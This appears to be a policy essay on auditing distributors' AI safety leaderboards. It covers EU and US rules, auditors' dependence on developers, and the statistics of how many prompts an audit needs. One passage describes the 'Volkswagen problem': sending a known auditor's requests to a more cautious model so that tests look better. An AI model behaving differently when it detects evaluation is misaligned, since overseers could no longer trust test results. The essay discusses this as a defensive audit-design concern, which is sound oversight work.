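The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess these models for systemic risk. They may skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. They must give evaluators enough time, computing power and information, and access that can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission.

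American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it does not require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties on large developers from 2027. An interview by Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) covered the weaknesses of both laws. Lawmakers have since considered stricter rules, and LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California was among the governments seeking mandatory audits.

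New York City requires audits even from companies that only use AI. Since 2023, employers there that rely on automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly independent bias audit. When Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found only 18 published audits. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law largely lets employers decide whether it applies to them, so a missing audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law. A law requiring audits of rankings could avoid this problem because a published ranking is easy to find.

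Academic rankings offer a smaller precedent. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they reveal about their models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), states on its first page that Kevin Klyman started a job at Google, one of the 13 companies scored, in October 2025. It adds that the team had finished all the scores by then, that he took no further part, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. Readers of the note know what to look for, but the reviewer came from the same team and the note doesn't give the date when Klyman began talking to Google.

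Almost none of this applies to a distributor in its role as a ranker.

| Standard or law | Whom it binds | Does it cover a distributor's ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 and the forum's 2026 conditions | Organisations that choose to follow them | Only if the distributor adopts them |
| AVERI's assurance levels | Nobody yet | No, they concern developers |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | No |
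| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | No |
| The Transparency Index's disclosures | Nobody else; they are the team's own practice | No |

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all signed the EU code and train models, so parts of the table can apply to them as developers. Microsoft might have to let an outsider test its most powerful model and still have no duty to let anyone check how it ranked that model against Claude.

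### Auditors who need the company's permission

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) explains that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Researchers who probe a model risk losing that access or facing legal threats. An evaluator who hopes to test a developer's next model therefore has a reason to judge the current one leniently, even if the fee is fixed and the contract doesn't mention results.

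Companies also control what evaluators may say. The Future of Life Institute collected the terms for models released in 2025. Outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5 needed approval to publish work they had done before its release, but could publish freely if they tested the released model independently. OpenAI had the final say over which of the testers' findings went into its own report. Google DeepMind paid its outside testers, did not name them, and had its own staff rate the severity of what they found.

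The terms for outside evaluators may be improving. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies promised in September to give them access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that the promise could achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends contracts that cover access, security, independence and legal protection, and suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't become too close to a company.

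An auditor of a ranking depends less on developers, because anyone can buy ordinary access to the models, but would still need the distributor's unpublished records. The distributor could promise access to those records for several years at a time, so that it couldn't dismiss an auditor after one unfavorable report.

Two proposals address how to fund independent evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund started by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. If companies ran the common fund, they would share an interest in leniency, as the members of MLCommons do. In Gujarat, the factories had no say over the fund or which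 auditors they were assigned. A clearinghouse could copy this by collecting a fee from each distributor and assigning it an accredited auditor at random.

The lottery would have to exclude auditors with conflicts of their own. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues in its first part that many of the forum's members share board members, former industry staff and donors. If most candidates had ties to the same few developers, drawing one at random would not help much.

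### What an audit of a safety ranking would contain

An audit suited to Microsoft's leaderboard would have four parts.

1. **Rules fixed in advance.** Before testing, the distributor gives the auditor a dated document that names the models and versions, the benchmark, the weights, the settings for guardrails and reasoning, the software that judges answers, the retest dates and the rule for declaring a tie. It also says what the ranking should measure. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating whether a test represents typical users or malicious ones, which would have stopped anyone from presenting HarmBench's plain requests as a measure of resistance to attack.
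2. **A log of changes.** The distributor records each later change with its date and reason, and shows the ranking under both the old and the new rule. The log also lists every test it ran, including those it didn't publish.
3. **Released answers.** Researchers receive each model's answer to each prompt, with the verdict. The public sees the verdicts and the harmless answers, but not working instructions for a weapon.
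4. **An outside rerun.** The auditor secretly draws a fifth of the models by lot and tests them again, first on the same prompts and then on new ones. It also has a second evaluator score the original answers.

The rerun should go through accounts that look like any customer's, because a company could send a known auditor's requests to a more cautious version of a model. Brundage calls this kind of risk the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Microsoft tests without guardrails, so it would have to let some of these accounts turn them off.

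An auditor could also use the rerun to look for favouritism directly. For each model it would subtract the failure rate in the rerun from the rate the distributor published, then compare two averages:

*tilt = average difference for models without a stake − average difference for models with a stake*

Suppose the published failure rates are on average 0.2 points too high for five models in which the distributor has no stake, and 1.0 point too low for five in which it has one. That is a difference of 1.2 points in the distributor's favour. With 400 prompts per model and failure rates near 5%, the margin of error is about 1.9 points if all the answers are independent, so chance could explain the difference. With 3,650 prompts per model, the margin would shrink to about 0.6 points, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the distributor would need to account for the difference.

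Like any rerun of HarmBench, this test can't detect whether a distributor chose a benchmark that favors the models it profits from. Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit and a fixed list of pollutants, but there is no comparable standard for which harms a safety ranking must count. An auditor could at least score the same models on two or three other benchmarks, named in advance, and publish the ranking from each.

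### How many prompts an audit needs

As in the earlier example of models A and B, 400 independent prompts per model reveal only gaps above about 3 percentage points when failure rates are near 5%. An auditor could therefore distinguish failure rates of 3% and 7%, but usually not 4.5% and 5.5%. To find how many prompts would bring the margin of error down to 1 point, turn the earlier formula round:

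*n = 1.96² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,650 prompts per model*

That is about nine times as many prompts as HarmBench contains. With that many, an *observed* gap of 1 point only just reaches the usual 5% significance threshold. If the *true* gap were 1 point, the auditor would observe a smaller, non-significant gap about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the true gap would require about 7,500 prompts.

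Sending the same 400 prompts nine times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but those prompts may still happen to favor one of the models. Repetition is therefore not a substitute for testing with a wider range of prompts.

Giving both models the same prompts can considerably reduce the number of prompts needed. Prompts that both models fail, or both refuse, don't show which is safer, so the comparison depends on the prompts where only one fails. The more their failures overlap, the fewer of these prompts there are, and the less noise they add. The table assumes that model A fails on 4.5% of prompts and model B on 5.5%.

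| Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (failures unrelated) | 4.25% | 5.25% | about 3,650 |
| 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | about 2,300 |
| 3.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | about 1,150 |

An auditor can't know the overlap before testing, but it could determine the overlap from the distributor's released answers and then decide how many new prompts to write. This is another reason to demand that the distributor release its answers.

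Ranking a full leaderboard also requires a stricter statistical threshold than comparing two models. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and if all twelve were equally safe, about three pairs would still appear to differ at the 5% level. Detecting a 1-point gap while keeping the chance of any false difference below 5% would take up to 10,800 prompts per model. Most of the cost would come from writing and checking new prompts. With a smaller budget, the auditor could ask the distributor to show models in groups and place a model higher only when the evidence distinguishes it from the group below.
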